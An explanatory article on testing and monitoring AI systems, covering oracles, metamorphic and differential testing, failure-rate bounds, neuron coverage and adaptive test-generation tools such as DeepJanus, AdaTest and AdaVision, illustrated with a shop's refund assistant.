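# Adaptive test generation and performance monitoring for the quality assurance of AI systems

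## How does testing an AI system differ from testing ordinary software?

Quality assurance of an AI system means checking that the system does what its owners and users need, both before release and during use. Much of this work relies on two practices. Adaptive test generation means producing tests automatically, using the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones. Performance monitoring means watching a system in use for failures and changes. Both practices grew out of ordinary software testing and still use its vocabulary, some of which doesn't fit learned systems well.

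Suppose an online shop has a refund assistant. The assistant consists of a language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a text), the shop's refund policy, and a prompt (the written instructions the model receives with every conversation). It handles 100,000 conversations a week. The owners don't know how many of these contain a wrong statement about a refund, such as a promise of money back on an item the policy excludes, but the true number is 200, or 0.2%.

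Testing the assistant involves several standard terms. A test case is one input to try, such as the message "I bought these shoes 40 days ago, can I still send them back?" The test oracle is whatever determines if the answer is correct. It can be a known answer, a rule, a person, or a judge model, which is a second language model that scores the first one's output. A failure is one observed case of wrong behaviour, and a fault is the defect behind it in the code, the data, the prompt or the learned parameters. Testers keep useful cases in a regression suite and rerun it after every change to the system. Coverage is the share of the program's code that the tests execute. Fuzzing means feeding the system large amounts of random or malformed input, such as order numbers full of emoji, to see if anything breaks. In mutation testing, an engineer checks the tests by deliberately adding a small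 defect, such as a refund limit of 300 days instead of the policy's 30, and seeing whether the suite detects it.

### What changes when behaviour is learned

If the shop had written the refund decision as ordinary code, one line would compare the days since purchase with 30. A coverage report would show whether any test had run that line, and a programmer who found it wrong could correct it. The assistant has no such line because it computes its answers from billions of learned parameters. Roughly the same code runs for every message, so a few tests can reach high code coverage and leave nearly all of the behaviour untested. Researchers have proposed replacing code coverage with neuron coverage, which is based on which units of the network the tests activate. According to Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, the fault may be in the data, the learning program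 or the underlying software framework. Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, points out that even a bug-free learning program can produce a model that misbehaves.

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) argues that a fault has no objective location even in ordinary code, so this contrast is easy to overstate. Programmers identify a fault by the change that made the failure go away. Many other changes would have worked too, so two teams debugging the same program may report different faults. The paper instead uses failure regions, which are sets of inputs on which the program fails and which a single change repairs. The idea also applies to the assistant, where "questions about sale items bought as gifts" could be a failure region even if nobody can name the parameters responsible. The paper's simplifying assumption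 that a repair causes no new failures carries over less well, because rewording a prompt can change the answers to questions that have nothing to do with gifts.

Correct answers are also harder to define. *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems* (Felderer and Ramler, 2021) describes how people write the rules before building a conventional program, whereas a learning algorithm looks for rules in examples. Correct answers are easier to define for the refund assistant than for many AI systems because it has a written policy. But the policy may not cover a customer who received the shoes as a gift, lost the receipt and writes on day 31 because the courier was late.

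The same prompt can also produce different answers on different runs. A language model normally picks each next token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how the same prompt can produce a different answer because it was processed in a different batch. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that variation between runs hardly affects tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but matters for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Providers may also replace a model without changing its name.

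How much this variation affects testing depends on what the tester measures. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites measurements in which accuracy on the same test set changed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. But in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), three runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 43 software requirements each had a success rate close to 96%, although the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten of the requirements. The overall rate can stay stable while individual results change, and a regression suite checks individual results. If an assistant answers a question wrongly one time in ten, a test that asks it once will miss the error nine times in ten.

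Finally, ordinary programs often fail visibly, by crashing. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, classes a crash as an implicit oracle, since nobody needs a specification to recognise it as wrong. By contrast, the assistant's false promise of a refund arrives on time, in polite and fluent prose, and the server records a success. Human checkers are only a partial safeguard. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues on the older GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models, which found that instruction-adapted versions were more often correct but also produced more plausible wrong answers, and that human participants overlooked some of the errors.

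### The oracle problem and two partial answers

A script can produce 10,000 test questions about refunds in minutes. If a trained employee needs three minutes to judge each answer, judging them all takes 500 hours. Telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour is often harder than producing inputs, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes the expected output of AI systems as potentially unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain. The problem is older than language models. Barr and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to 1978, and they discuss programs that people write to find an answer they do not yet have.

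Metamorphic testing avoids the need for a known answer by comparing answers with each other. Chen, Cheung and Yiu, in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998, posted online in 2020), proposed building new test cases from ones that had apparently succeeded. The tester states a relation of the form

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂)),

which reads: if two inputs stand in a certain relation, the system's outputs must stand in a matching one. For the refund assistant, x₁ could be the question about the 40-day-old shoes and x₂ the same question in other words. The decision must be the same. If the assistant refuses one customer and pays the other, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester can tell without opening the policy.

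*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes the largest trial of this method on language models. The team collected 191 metamorphic relations from the literature, implemented 36 and ran about 561,000 tests on three models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 18% of the tests violated their relation, though the rate ranged from 0% to 80% across relations. The team checked 937 violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real failures. The others often occurred because the rewording had changed the meaning of the input when it should have preserved it, or had not changed it as intended.

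Because the test questions came from labelled datasets, Cho and colleagues could also see what the method missed. In about 27% of all tests, the model's answer to the original question was wrong but the relation held, because the model made a similar mistake on both versions. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the relation broke, so the relations flagged only about a quarter of the wrong original answers. The relations also broke in 11% of tests where the original answer was right. Some of these must be false alarms, but the figure suggests that the method also found failures on the reworded question that the labels alone would not have revealed. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so these proportions may not carry over, but the weakness remains, because paraphrasing cannot expose an error that the assistant makes consistently, such as always stating a 60-day limit.

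In differential testing, a tester gives the same input to several systems and looks for disagreement. The shop could send each test question to its assistant and to a second company's model with the same policy and prompt, and have an employee review only the conversations where the two decisions differ. Seca reports that Audee, a tool built on this idea, found 26 previously unknown bugs in the software frameworks that run neural networks. But a disagreement does not show which system is wrong, and agreement proves little if both models misread the same ambiguous sentence in the policy, which may well happen if their training data is similar.

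### Finding faults and estimating the failure rate

Testers have two aims, and a test suite that serves one can be nearly useless for the other. Frankl and colleagues call the two approaches debug testing and operational testing. In debug testing, testers look for failures in order to remove the underlying faults, so they choose inputs that seem likely to cause failures. In operational testing, they want to know how often the system will fail in use, so they draw inputs at random from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs the system receives in real use.

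In symbols, the failure rate is

p = Σ P(x) · q(x),

where P(x) is the share of real conversations that bring input x and q(x) is the chance that the system fails on it. Zhao gives the version for a program with fixed answers, in which q(x) is always 0 or 1. A tester who hunts for faults looks for any x with a high q(x), however rare it is. A tester who wants the rate needs P(x) as well.

The number of faults is a poor guide to p. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. At the refund shop, suppose fifty faults each produce one wrong statement a year and one fault about sale items produces 40 a week.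 Repairing all fifty would remove about one of the 200 weekly failures, while repairing the sale-item fault would remove 40.

By this arithmetic, operational testing seems better even for improving a system, since random draws tend to hit the frequent failures first. Frankl and colleagues compared the two approaches in simple probabilistic models and found cases in which each produces the more reliable program. The result depends largely on whether the tester guesses correctly where the faults are. They also measured a fault's importance only by how often it causes a failure, although a rare failure can be serious.

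The estimate depends just as much on the profile. In an evaluation that Zhao cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. It would answer about 87% of a user's questions correctly if nine in ten were of the easier kind and the rest of the harder kind, and about 59% if the mix were reversed.

### A pass is a statistical statement

Felderer and Ramler observe that conventional practice treats every deviation from expected behaviour as a defect to repair, whereas the owners of an AI system with 99% accuracy accept that it fails in about one run in a hundred. Passing a test can therefore support an estimate of how often the system fails, but it cannot show that the system is correct.

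Suppose testers draw n conversations at random and find no failure. If the true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show a rate below 0.2%, the testers need 3/0.002 = 1,500 conversations without a failure.

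| Conversations checked, no failure found | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of this result for the refund assistant (true rate 0.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The owners should thus expect to see no failures in a run of 100 conversations, even though 200 customers a week receive wrong information. If the sample contains one failure, the 3 in the bound becomes about 4.7, and the testers need some 2,400 conversations to support the same claim. This can happen by bad luck, since even an assistant that fails only once in 10,000 conversations has about a 14% chance of failing at least once in the run of 1,500. To show a failure rate as low as 0.01%, the testers need 30,000 conversations without a failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which studies models with error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%,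 treats the cost of random sampling as the main practical obstacle.

The calculation depends on conditions that a real test can easily break. The sample has to come from the operational profile, because 1,500 passes on questions that an engineer made up don't bound the error rate for future customers. The oracle has to be accurate. If it catches only half of the wrong statements, the bound from a clean run of 1,500 doubles to 0.4%. The conversations have to be independent, and Zhao warns that 2,000 responses can hold far less information than 2,000 independent trials when they share users, incidents or retrieved documents. The system and its use also have to stay the same, so new evidence is needed after a new prompt, a new model version or drift, which is a change over time in what customers ask or in which answers are correct.

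### A difference of degree

Despite these differences, AI testing shares problems and methods with ordinary software testing. Research into generating test inputs automatically already spanned nearly four decades when Barr and colleagues wrote about it. Engineers have been able to generate tests for Java programs with Randoop since 2007 and with EvoSuite since 2011. Randoop uses the results of earlier calls to choose later ones. *Improving The Effectiveness of Automatically Generated Test Suites Using Metamorphic Testing* (2020) used mutation testing to compare generated suites with the developers' own. Some ordinary programs also give varying outputs, and testers check them with statistical versions of metamorphic relations. Fault-tolerant systems have long run several versions of a program side by side and chosen the output by vote.

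Companies also routinely monitor ordinary software in operation, tracking crashes, delays and complaints. Zhang and colleagues describe runtime monitoring and A/B tests, in which two groups of customers use two versions of a system, as established ways to examine a learned model after release. To improve on conventional testing, adaptive methods therefore have to outperform a maintained regression suite, coverage-guided test generation and working alarms, which is much harder than outperforming a folder of hand-written checks.

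## How can a test generator learn from earlier results where to look next?

A regression suite asks the same questions after every change, whatever the answers were last time. An adaptive generator uses the answers. If the refund assistant has just made two mistakes about sale items, the next batch contains more questions about sale items, or about something close to them, such as sale items bought as gifts. Most adaptive generators follow some version of this loop:

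1. Propose a batch of inputs.
2. Run the system on them.
3. Score each output with the test oracle.
4. Update a picture of where failures lie.
5. Use the picture to propose the next batch, and repeat until the budget runs out or new results stop changing the picture.

The picture can be as simple as a table of tests and failures per topic, or as elaborate as a second model that predicts the assistant's answers. In symbols, the generator picks

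x_next = argmax a(x | H),

where H is the list of inputs tried so far with their scores, and a is a number for how promising it looks to test x next. In purely random testing, H plays no part. The methods below differ mainly in what they use for a.

Scoring mistakes do more damage in adaptive testing than in a fixed test suite. If a judge model wrongly marks polite refusals as failures, the generator will produce hundreds more questions that provoke polite refusals.

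### Digging and exploring

A generator must divide its tests between areas where it has already found failures (exploitation) and areas where it hasn't (exploration). Suppose the shop can run 300 test conversations, all hard questions on three topics, and starts with 20 on each topic. The generator has no access to the true failure rates in the second column.

| Topic | True failure rate on hard questions | Failures in first 20 tests | 95% upper bound |
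|---|---|---|---|
| Late returns | 2% | 0 | 14% |
| Sale items | 5% | 2 | 28% |
| Gifts | 10% | 0 | 14% |

Gifts are the worst topic, but the first 20 tests of it all passed. With a 10% failure rate, this happens about one time in eight (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). A generator that only targets the topic with the highest failure rate so far now puts all 240 remaining tests into sale items. Those tests should find about 12 more failures, many of them probably repeats of the same fault, while the problem with gifts goes undetected.

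A simple remedy is to test the topic with the highest upper bound instead of the highest observed rate. Sale items still come first. But after 60 more tests and three more failures, their total is 5 failures in 80 tests, and their upper bound has dropped to about 13%, just below that of the other two topics. The generator then switches to those. If it runs 30 tests on each, there should be about three failures on gifts and perhaps one on late returns. Gifts now have the highest upper bound, so the last 120 tests go there and produce about 12 failures. The expected total is about 19 failures instead of 12, and the shop has found two problem areas instead of one.

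Exploration doesn't always find more failures. If the other two topics had been as free of failures as they looked, the 60 exploratory tests would have found nothing, and the generator would have missed about three failures on sale items. Real generators also don't start with inputs neatly sorted into three topics, so they need another way to identify which untested inputs resemble an earlier failure.

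### Learning a model of the system

In learning-based testing, the generator infers a simplified model of the system that reproduces every test result so far. It then looks for an input for which the model predicts that the system will give a wrong answer, or for which its prediction is uncertain, and tries that input on the real system. *Beyond Pass/Fail* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025) reviews 52 papers on the method and traces it to Weyuker's doctoral research in the early 1980s.

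After 40 conversations, for example, a small decision tree might reproduce all of the refund assistant's decisions with the rule "pay if the purchase is at most 30 days old or the message mentions a gift". The policy makes no exception for gifts, so the tree predicts that the assistant will wrongly refund a gift bought 200 days ago. The generator then writes a test message about such a gift. If the assistant promises the refund, the tester has found a failure. If it refuses, the tree was wrong, and the next tree has to fit the new result too, perhaps with a separate limit for gifts.

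Testers can also use this method to decide when to stop. According to Rahman and Eisty, Budd and Angluin proposed in 1982 that a test set is adequate if the model inferred from it is equivalent to the system. In practice, testers stop when the model is close enough to the system, when it has not changed for several rounds, or when they have enough tests.

Most of the evidence comes from ordinary programs, where one study found that testing with a learned model exposed errors faster than random testing did. The usual tools learn state machines, which suit a communication protocol with a few dozen states much better than an assistant that accepts any text. Cherniavsky and Smith also showed in 1987 that inferring a program from its behaviour is harder than testing it. The learned model of the assistant can therefore only be rough. It may still help pick good tests, but the stopping rule is no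 longer reliable, because a tree with no variable for lost receipts can stay unchanged for a hundred rounds while the assistant mishandles every customer without a receipt.

### Search by mutation and selection

A generator can also work without a model of the system, by making small changes to inputs and keeping the most promising results. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) describes DeepJanus, a tool that looks for pairs of similar inputs where the system handles one correctly and fails on the other. Riccio and Tonella call the set of such pairs the frontier of behaviours. They tried DeepJanus on a classifier of handwritten digits and a simulated self-driving car.

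The search begins with inputs that the system handles correctly. DeepJanus copies each one twice and changes one copy slightly, for instance by moving a point on the curve that describes a digit or a road. It then scores each pair (m₁, m₂) in two ways:

- f₁ = (distance to the nearest pair already stored) − k · (distance between m₁ and m₂), which the search tries to make large;
- f₂ = eval(m₁) · eval(m₂) if this product is positive, and −1 otherwise, which the search tries to make small.

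The function eval is positive when the system behaves correctly and negative when it fails. For digits, it is the classifier's confidence in the right digit minus its highest confidence in any other. For driving, it measures how much room the car had left before leaving its lane. So f₂ shrinks as a pair approaches a failure and drops to −1 when one member fails. The search keeps the pairs with the best scores, mutates them again and selects from both parents and offspring, for 4,000 generations in the digit experiment and 100 in the driving one.

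The first term of f₁ makes the search explore. In early runs without it, the search tended to get stuck and covered only a tiny part of the frontier. DeepJanus also replaces some of the weakest pairs with new ones from the original inputs, preferring inputs that have not yet led to a stored pair.

To test whether the frontier reflects a system's quality, Riccio and Tonella trained a good and a poor version of each system. The digit classifiers had accuracies of 99% and 84%. Human participants could read 82 of 90 misclassified digits from the poor version's frontier but only 69 of 90 from the good version's, and they were less sure of their answers on the good version's digits. For the car, the search found roads on which each version left its lane. Of these roads, 56 of 229 for the poor version met American guidelines on how sharp a bend may be, compared with 1 of 142 for the good version.

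This kind of search needs a graded score. If the oracle reports only "right" or "wrong", a question that the assistant nearly gets wrong receives the same result as an easy one, so the results can't guide the search toward failures. The shop could create a graded score by asking each question 20 times and subtracting one half from the share of correct answers. Each test would then take 20 queries instead of one, but it would also show which questions the assistant answers wrongly only occasionally.

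### Reinforcement learning in a simulator

Some failures need a sequence of events. Adaptive stress testing looks for such sequences in a simulator, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the learning program plays the system's adversary: it controls disturbances in the environment and receives a reward for causing failures, and a larger one if the disturbances were likely. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the aim as

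maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E,

where the s are states of the simulation, the a are disturbances and E is the set of failure states, such as collisions. In other words, the program searches for the most likely course of events that ends in a failure.

In each step of the loop described in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the learning program chooses a disturbance, and the simulator applies it and lets the tested system respond. The simulator then returns the probability of the disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. The program turns both into a reward and chooses again. Because most runs end without a failure, especially early in the search, *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) includes a fixed penalty for such runs and an optional term that ranks them, so that the program can learn from near misses.

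The shop could do the same with simulated customers. Suppose the assistant makes a false promise when a customer mentions a gift (one conversation in 10) and then disputes the first answer (one in 5 of those), a path with a probability of 0.02. Suppose it also fails when a customer switches to Latin halfway through, which happens in one conversation in 100,000. A search that only counts failures treats the two as equal, but adaptive stress testing ranks the first higher because it is more likely.

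This method comes closer to operational testing than the others because it accounts for how likely each input is. But it looks for the single most likely path to failure, and many rarer paths may together cause more failures. The probabilities also come from the simulator, so if the simulated customers argue less than real ones, the search will rank the failures wrongly.

### Neuron coverage

The methods so far use only what goes into the system and what comes out. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed looking inside. They argued that a set of tests which leaves many neurons (the units of a neural network) inactive has probably left much of the network's behaviour untested. The neuron coverage of a test set T is

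NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|,

where N is the set of neurons, out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x, and t is a threshold that the tester chooses. (The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all x", but its text and its worked example need "at least one".)

As an example, take a network with five neurons and two test questions:

| Question about | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ | n₅ |
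|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A late return | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A sale item | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first question activates n₁ and n₃, so coverage is 2/5, or 40%. The second also activates n₂, which raises coverage to 60%. A coverage-guided generator would now look for a question that raises n₄ or n₅ above 0.5. A reworded question about late returns that activates only n₁ and n₃ would not increase coverage, even if the assistant answered it incorrectly.

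The result depends heavily on the threshold t. The same two questions reach 100% coverage with t = 0 and 20% with t = 0.75. Real networks behave similarly. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports that a small digit classifier, run on its standard test images, reached 100% at a threshold of 0, 31% at 0.5 and 24% at 0.75.

DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built, combines coverage with differential testing. It takes several networks trained for the same task and an input that all of them put in the same class c. It picks one network j and one neuron n that no test has activated yet, and then changes the input in small steps to increase

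Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x).

Here F_k(x)[c] is network k's confidence in class c, and f_n(x) is the output of the chosen neuron. Raising the first two parts pushes network j to disagree with the others, and raising the third activates the neuron. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three parts. Because the tool can read the networks' parameters, it can calculate which change to the input raises the total fastest. It keeps the input once the networks disagree. In tests on 15 networks for images, driving and malware detection, DeepXplore found thousands of disagreements, on average about one a second on a laptop.

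This success doesn't show that the coverage term helped. Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on digit classifiers three times with the term and three times without it. With the term, the tool found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements, but the altered images differed 7% to 30% more from the originals. Pei and colleagues consider this a good trade-off, because a tool can inflate the number of disagreements by making tiny changes to one image that already causes one. The choice is again between digging around a known failure and exploring elsewhere, and the coverage term favors exploring.

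### Does higher coverage lead to more failures?

Many researchers later proposed finer versions of neuron coverage, on the assumption that tests with higher coverage reveal more errors. The original version is too easy to satisfy. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, reached 100% neuron coverage of a small digit classifier with two images and found many failures afterwards. A generator that relied on neuron coverage would have had no guidance after the second test.

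Finer measures leave more room for coverage to rise, but the experiments that supported them had a common flaw. Researchers typically added adversarial inputs (inputs altered so that the network gets them wrong) to a test set, saw coverage rise, and concluded that coverage responds to errors. But the rise could have come from the larger test set alone. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, using a measure that divides each neuron's usual output range into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Their 5,000 original images covered 58.5% of the sections. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised this to 63.8%, while adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

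Chen and colleagues then compared test sets of equal size across nine combinations of network and dataset. In general, the five measures based on neuron activation did not rise reliably with the share of inputs that caused errors. A measure of surprise, which compares the network's internal response to a test with its responses to the training data, did better, correlating at least moderately with errors in more than half of the combinations. However, it requires the training data, which users of commercial language models rarely have.

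Deokuliar, Sangwan and colleagues report a more favourable result in *Improving Testing of Deep-learning Systems*, though it raises the same question of size. They added images from DeepXplore to a set of digit tests, and the new set detected about 6% more deliberately damaged networks. But it was also 8% to 11% larger, and they had added only images that the network under test got wrong.

All of these experiments used image, speech or malware networks, mostly small ones. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic study of coverage on transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. It covers six open models (BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, GPT-2, LLaMA and T5) with 12 million to 7 billion parameters. The tasks were sorting news by topic, judging sentiment, matching questions, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, translation and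 summarisation. The seven coverage criteria were plain neuron coverage, the section measure that Chen and colleagues used, two that count neurons pushed outside their usual range, two based on how neurons in a layer vary together, and one based on causal links between layers.

Ren and colleagues separated the effect of errors on coverage from the effect of extra inputs. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 altered texts that it still got right or 5,000 that it now got wrong. For example, the typo "Htow" for "How" might be harmless, while "medicwne" for "medicine" changed the model's answer. Adding the texts that the model got wrong raised coverage by only 0.32% more than adding the ones it got right (another passage of the paper gives 0.28%). Nearly all of the rise therefore came from adding new texts, whether or not the model got them wrong.

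Coverage did somewhat better as a guide for producing new tests. In this experiment, the generator started with 1,000 texts and changed them by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. When a change increased coverage, the generator kept the new text and changed it further. Each strategy produced 10,000 texts.

| Guidance | Texts that changed the model's answer, out of 10,000 |
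|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Neurons outside their usual range, in either direction | 1,815 |
| Neurons above their usual range | 1,801 |
| All three combined | 2,045 |

Combining all three produced 456 more failures, a gain of 4.56 percentage points, which is the figure in the paper's abstract. The figure in the introduction, 3.35%, matches none of the reported results. Ren and colleagues call the improvement slight, although it means 29% more failures for the same number of texts. In translation and summarisation, the combined guidance also lowered output quality more than random mutation did. BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference text, fell by 10.7% instead of 7.1%.

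Plain neuron coverage, the measure from 2017, contributed almost nothing. Its 15 extra texts could easily be due to chance, since two independent samples of this size would typically differ by about 50 texts even if the strategies were equally good. The gain from the combined criteria is too large to attribute to chance, but coverage may not explain all of it. The guided generator mutated some texts repeatedly, whereas the random baseline seems to have altered only the original 1,000. A text with several changes is more likely to produce a different answer, and sometimes the right answer will have changed as well. A fairer baseline would keep the same number of texts for further mutation but choose them at random. Guidance also takes computing time that random testing could use to run more tests.

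### Coverage as a measure of variety

The best defence of coverage is that it measures how varied a test set is. Ren and colleagues tested this by comparing their 5,000 varied texts with sets made of slightly altered copies of a few texts. A good measure should give the varied set the highest score, even when the set of near-copies is larger. The scores were in the expected order in 26 of 33 configurations (combinations of a criterion, its settings and a model) on the classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 on translation and summarisation. In a second test, coverage correctly ranked sets from a single category, such as sports news, against sets from two categories in 30 of 33 configurations. Most of the exceptions involved either low thresholds, where nearly every set scored close to 100%, or the two criteria based on how neurons vary together, one of which depends on the order of the inputs.

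These comparisons were easy, because anyone reading the texts could have seen which set was more varied. Still, they make the earlier results less discouraging. If coverage measures variety, it should rise when Chen and colleagues add 5,000 ordinary images, and there is no reason to expect it to rise more for errors than for noise. A generator could use coverage to avoid repeating similar tests, as DeepJanus does with distance to stored pairs, and use a different signal to search for failures.

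Even this use requires the refund shop to have access to the model's neurons. If the shop rents the model from a provider, it usually sees only the model's input and output text, so it would have to judge variety from the questions, for example by their topic, wording and purchase details.

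## How do people and language models write tests for other models?

A language model can write hundreds of test questions in minutes, but many of them will be unusable. People take longer to think up questions but can quickly tell whether one makes sense, so several tools have a language model propose tests and a person choose among them. In newer tools, language models also choose the tests.

### Checklists and templates

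Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method for testing language models largely by hand. The tester fills in a table. Its rows are capabilities, such as handling negation, names, typos or the order of events. Its columns are three types of test:

- a minimum functionality test checks simple inputs with known answers;
- an invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the customer's name;
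- a directional test changes something that should move the output in a known direction.

The last two are forms of metamorphic testing. The tester can produce many cases at once by writing a template such as "Can I return {item} that I bought {number} days ago?", and a language model can suggest words for the blanks.

Even this simple method exposed severe problems in commercial sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive, negative or neutral. In 2019, Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's classifiers failed on 90% to 100% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

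To find out which part of CheckList helps, Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with experience in natural language processing two hours to test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. They assigned six people to each of three conditions.

| Average per participant | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
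| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated worth fixing or worse | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the one-page list. The templates multiplied the number of cases by 40 but added less than one bug on average, and with only six people per condition, that difference could easily be chance. An adaptive tool should therefore be compared with testers who have a good list of topics, because testers with no guidance are much easier to beat.

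The list also helped people who knew their system well. In a five-hour session, the Microsoft team responsible for one of the sentiment classifiers implemented about 20 new tests and found many bugs that years of customer reports and in-house benchmarks had not revealed.

### A session with AdaTest

A CheckList test suite doesn't respond to its own results. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, added this feedback in a tool called AdaTest. Suppose an employee of the refund shop wants to check how the assistant handles sale items, which the policy excludes from refunds. The employee opens a topic called "Sale items" and enters four questions that the assistant already answers correctly. The session then repeats these steps:

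1. AdaTest puts up to seven tests from the topic into a prompt and has a language model (GPT-3 in the original) write more like them, typically 25 to 150. The tests that came closest to failure go near the end of the prompt, where they have the most influence.
2. AdaTest runs the new questions on the assistant and gives each a failure score. For the shop, this could be the number of replies out of ten that promise a refund, as counted by a judge model.
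3. The employee sees only the questions with the highest scores, keeps the valid ones and sorts them into subtopics. The kept questions feed the next prompt.

The session might go like this:

| Round | Proposed question | Replies promising a refund | Employee's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The coat was on sale, but the zip broke on the first day." | 6 of 10 | Reject: the policy does cover faulty goods |
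| 1 | "My aunt bought me this coat in your sale. Can I return it?" | 2 of 10 | Keep |
| 2 | "My aunt gave me a coat from your sale and it's too small." | 5 of 10 | Keep |
| 3 | "I got this coat for my birthday and it doesn't fit. The tag says 50% off." | 8 of 10 | Keep, and open a subtopic for gifts |

The employee never had to think of asking about gifts. A question that the assistant usually answered correctly guided the search, and each round moved closer to the fault. Rejecting the test about the broken zip was just as important, because otherwise the next rounds would have been full of tests about faulty goods, for which a refund is the right answer.

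Ribeiro and Lundberg saw the same kind of rise in a sentiment classifier. Its confidence that a remark was positive went from 0 for "This is not good" to 0.28 for a similar remark about pizza, 0.6 for one about Thai escargot, and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

After testing a system, developers repair it and test it again. Say the shop adds a sentence to the assistant's prompt saying that gifts from a sale can't be returned. In the next session, the assistant refuses to take back a full-price gift bought ten days ago. Ribeiro and Lundberg repeatedly ran into such overcorrections. After they fine-tuned a sentiment classifier (trained it further on new examples) to stop labelling neutral statements about immigration as negative, it labelled "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. They needed a second round of tests and repairs to correct this.

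### How much do adaptive suggestions help?

Ribeiro and Lundberg asked ten people with a background in machine learning to test a commercial sentiment classifier and GPT-2, an early language model. The participants had eight minutes per task, and used AdaTest for half the tasks and CheckList for the rest, in random order. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. A participant found fewer with AdaTest in only one case, and the difference was a single test.

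In a second study, 24 people without technical training looked for harmless political statements that a moderation system labelled as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with a tool that showed the system's label while they typed. But everyone used the simpler tool first, so they had some practice before using AdaTest. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that this could explain a factor of at most 2.5, which would still leave a fourfold gain. Half of the participants were progressive and half conservative, and outside raters approved their tests twice as often when participants wrote from their own political perspective as when they imitated the other side. A shop may therefore get worse tests if only its lawyers play the customers.

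The figures of five and ten count failures, although Ribeiro and Lundberg often call them bugs. They removed near-duplicates, but the remarks about pizza, escargot and eggs may still come from one fault. The comparison also doesn't separate AdaTest's two advantages, which are that it writes the questions for the user and that it learns from earlier results. A language model that wrote questions without feedback might have provided much of the gain.

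Gao, Ilharco and colleagues came closer to separating the two in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022). Their tool, AdaVision, tests systems that recognise objects or describe pictures. The user types a topic such as "stop sign", and AdaVision retrieves matching pictures from a collection of five billion. The user then marks some of the system's answers as right or wrong, and the next search combines the topic with up to three of the marked pictures, favouring those the system got wrong. If the system missed a snow-covered stop sign, for example, the search retrieves more snow-covered signs.

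Forty participants each did one round with AdaVision and one with a version that had search but no adaptive features. They found close to twice as many failures with AdaVision. Twelve found at least two separate bugs with it, compared with one participant with the other version. The bug count matters more for quality assurance because each bug is a group of related failures that may have a common cause. Besides adapting its retrieval, AdaVision suggested topics and predicted which answers were wrong, so the study doesn't show how much each feature contributed. In a separate experiment on 12 topics, adaptive retrieval alone found more failures in 100 pictures than searching by topic name did.

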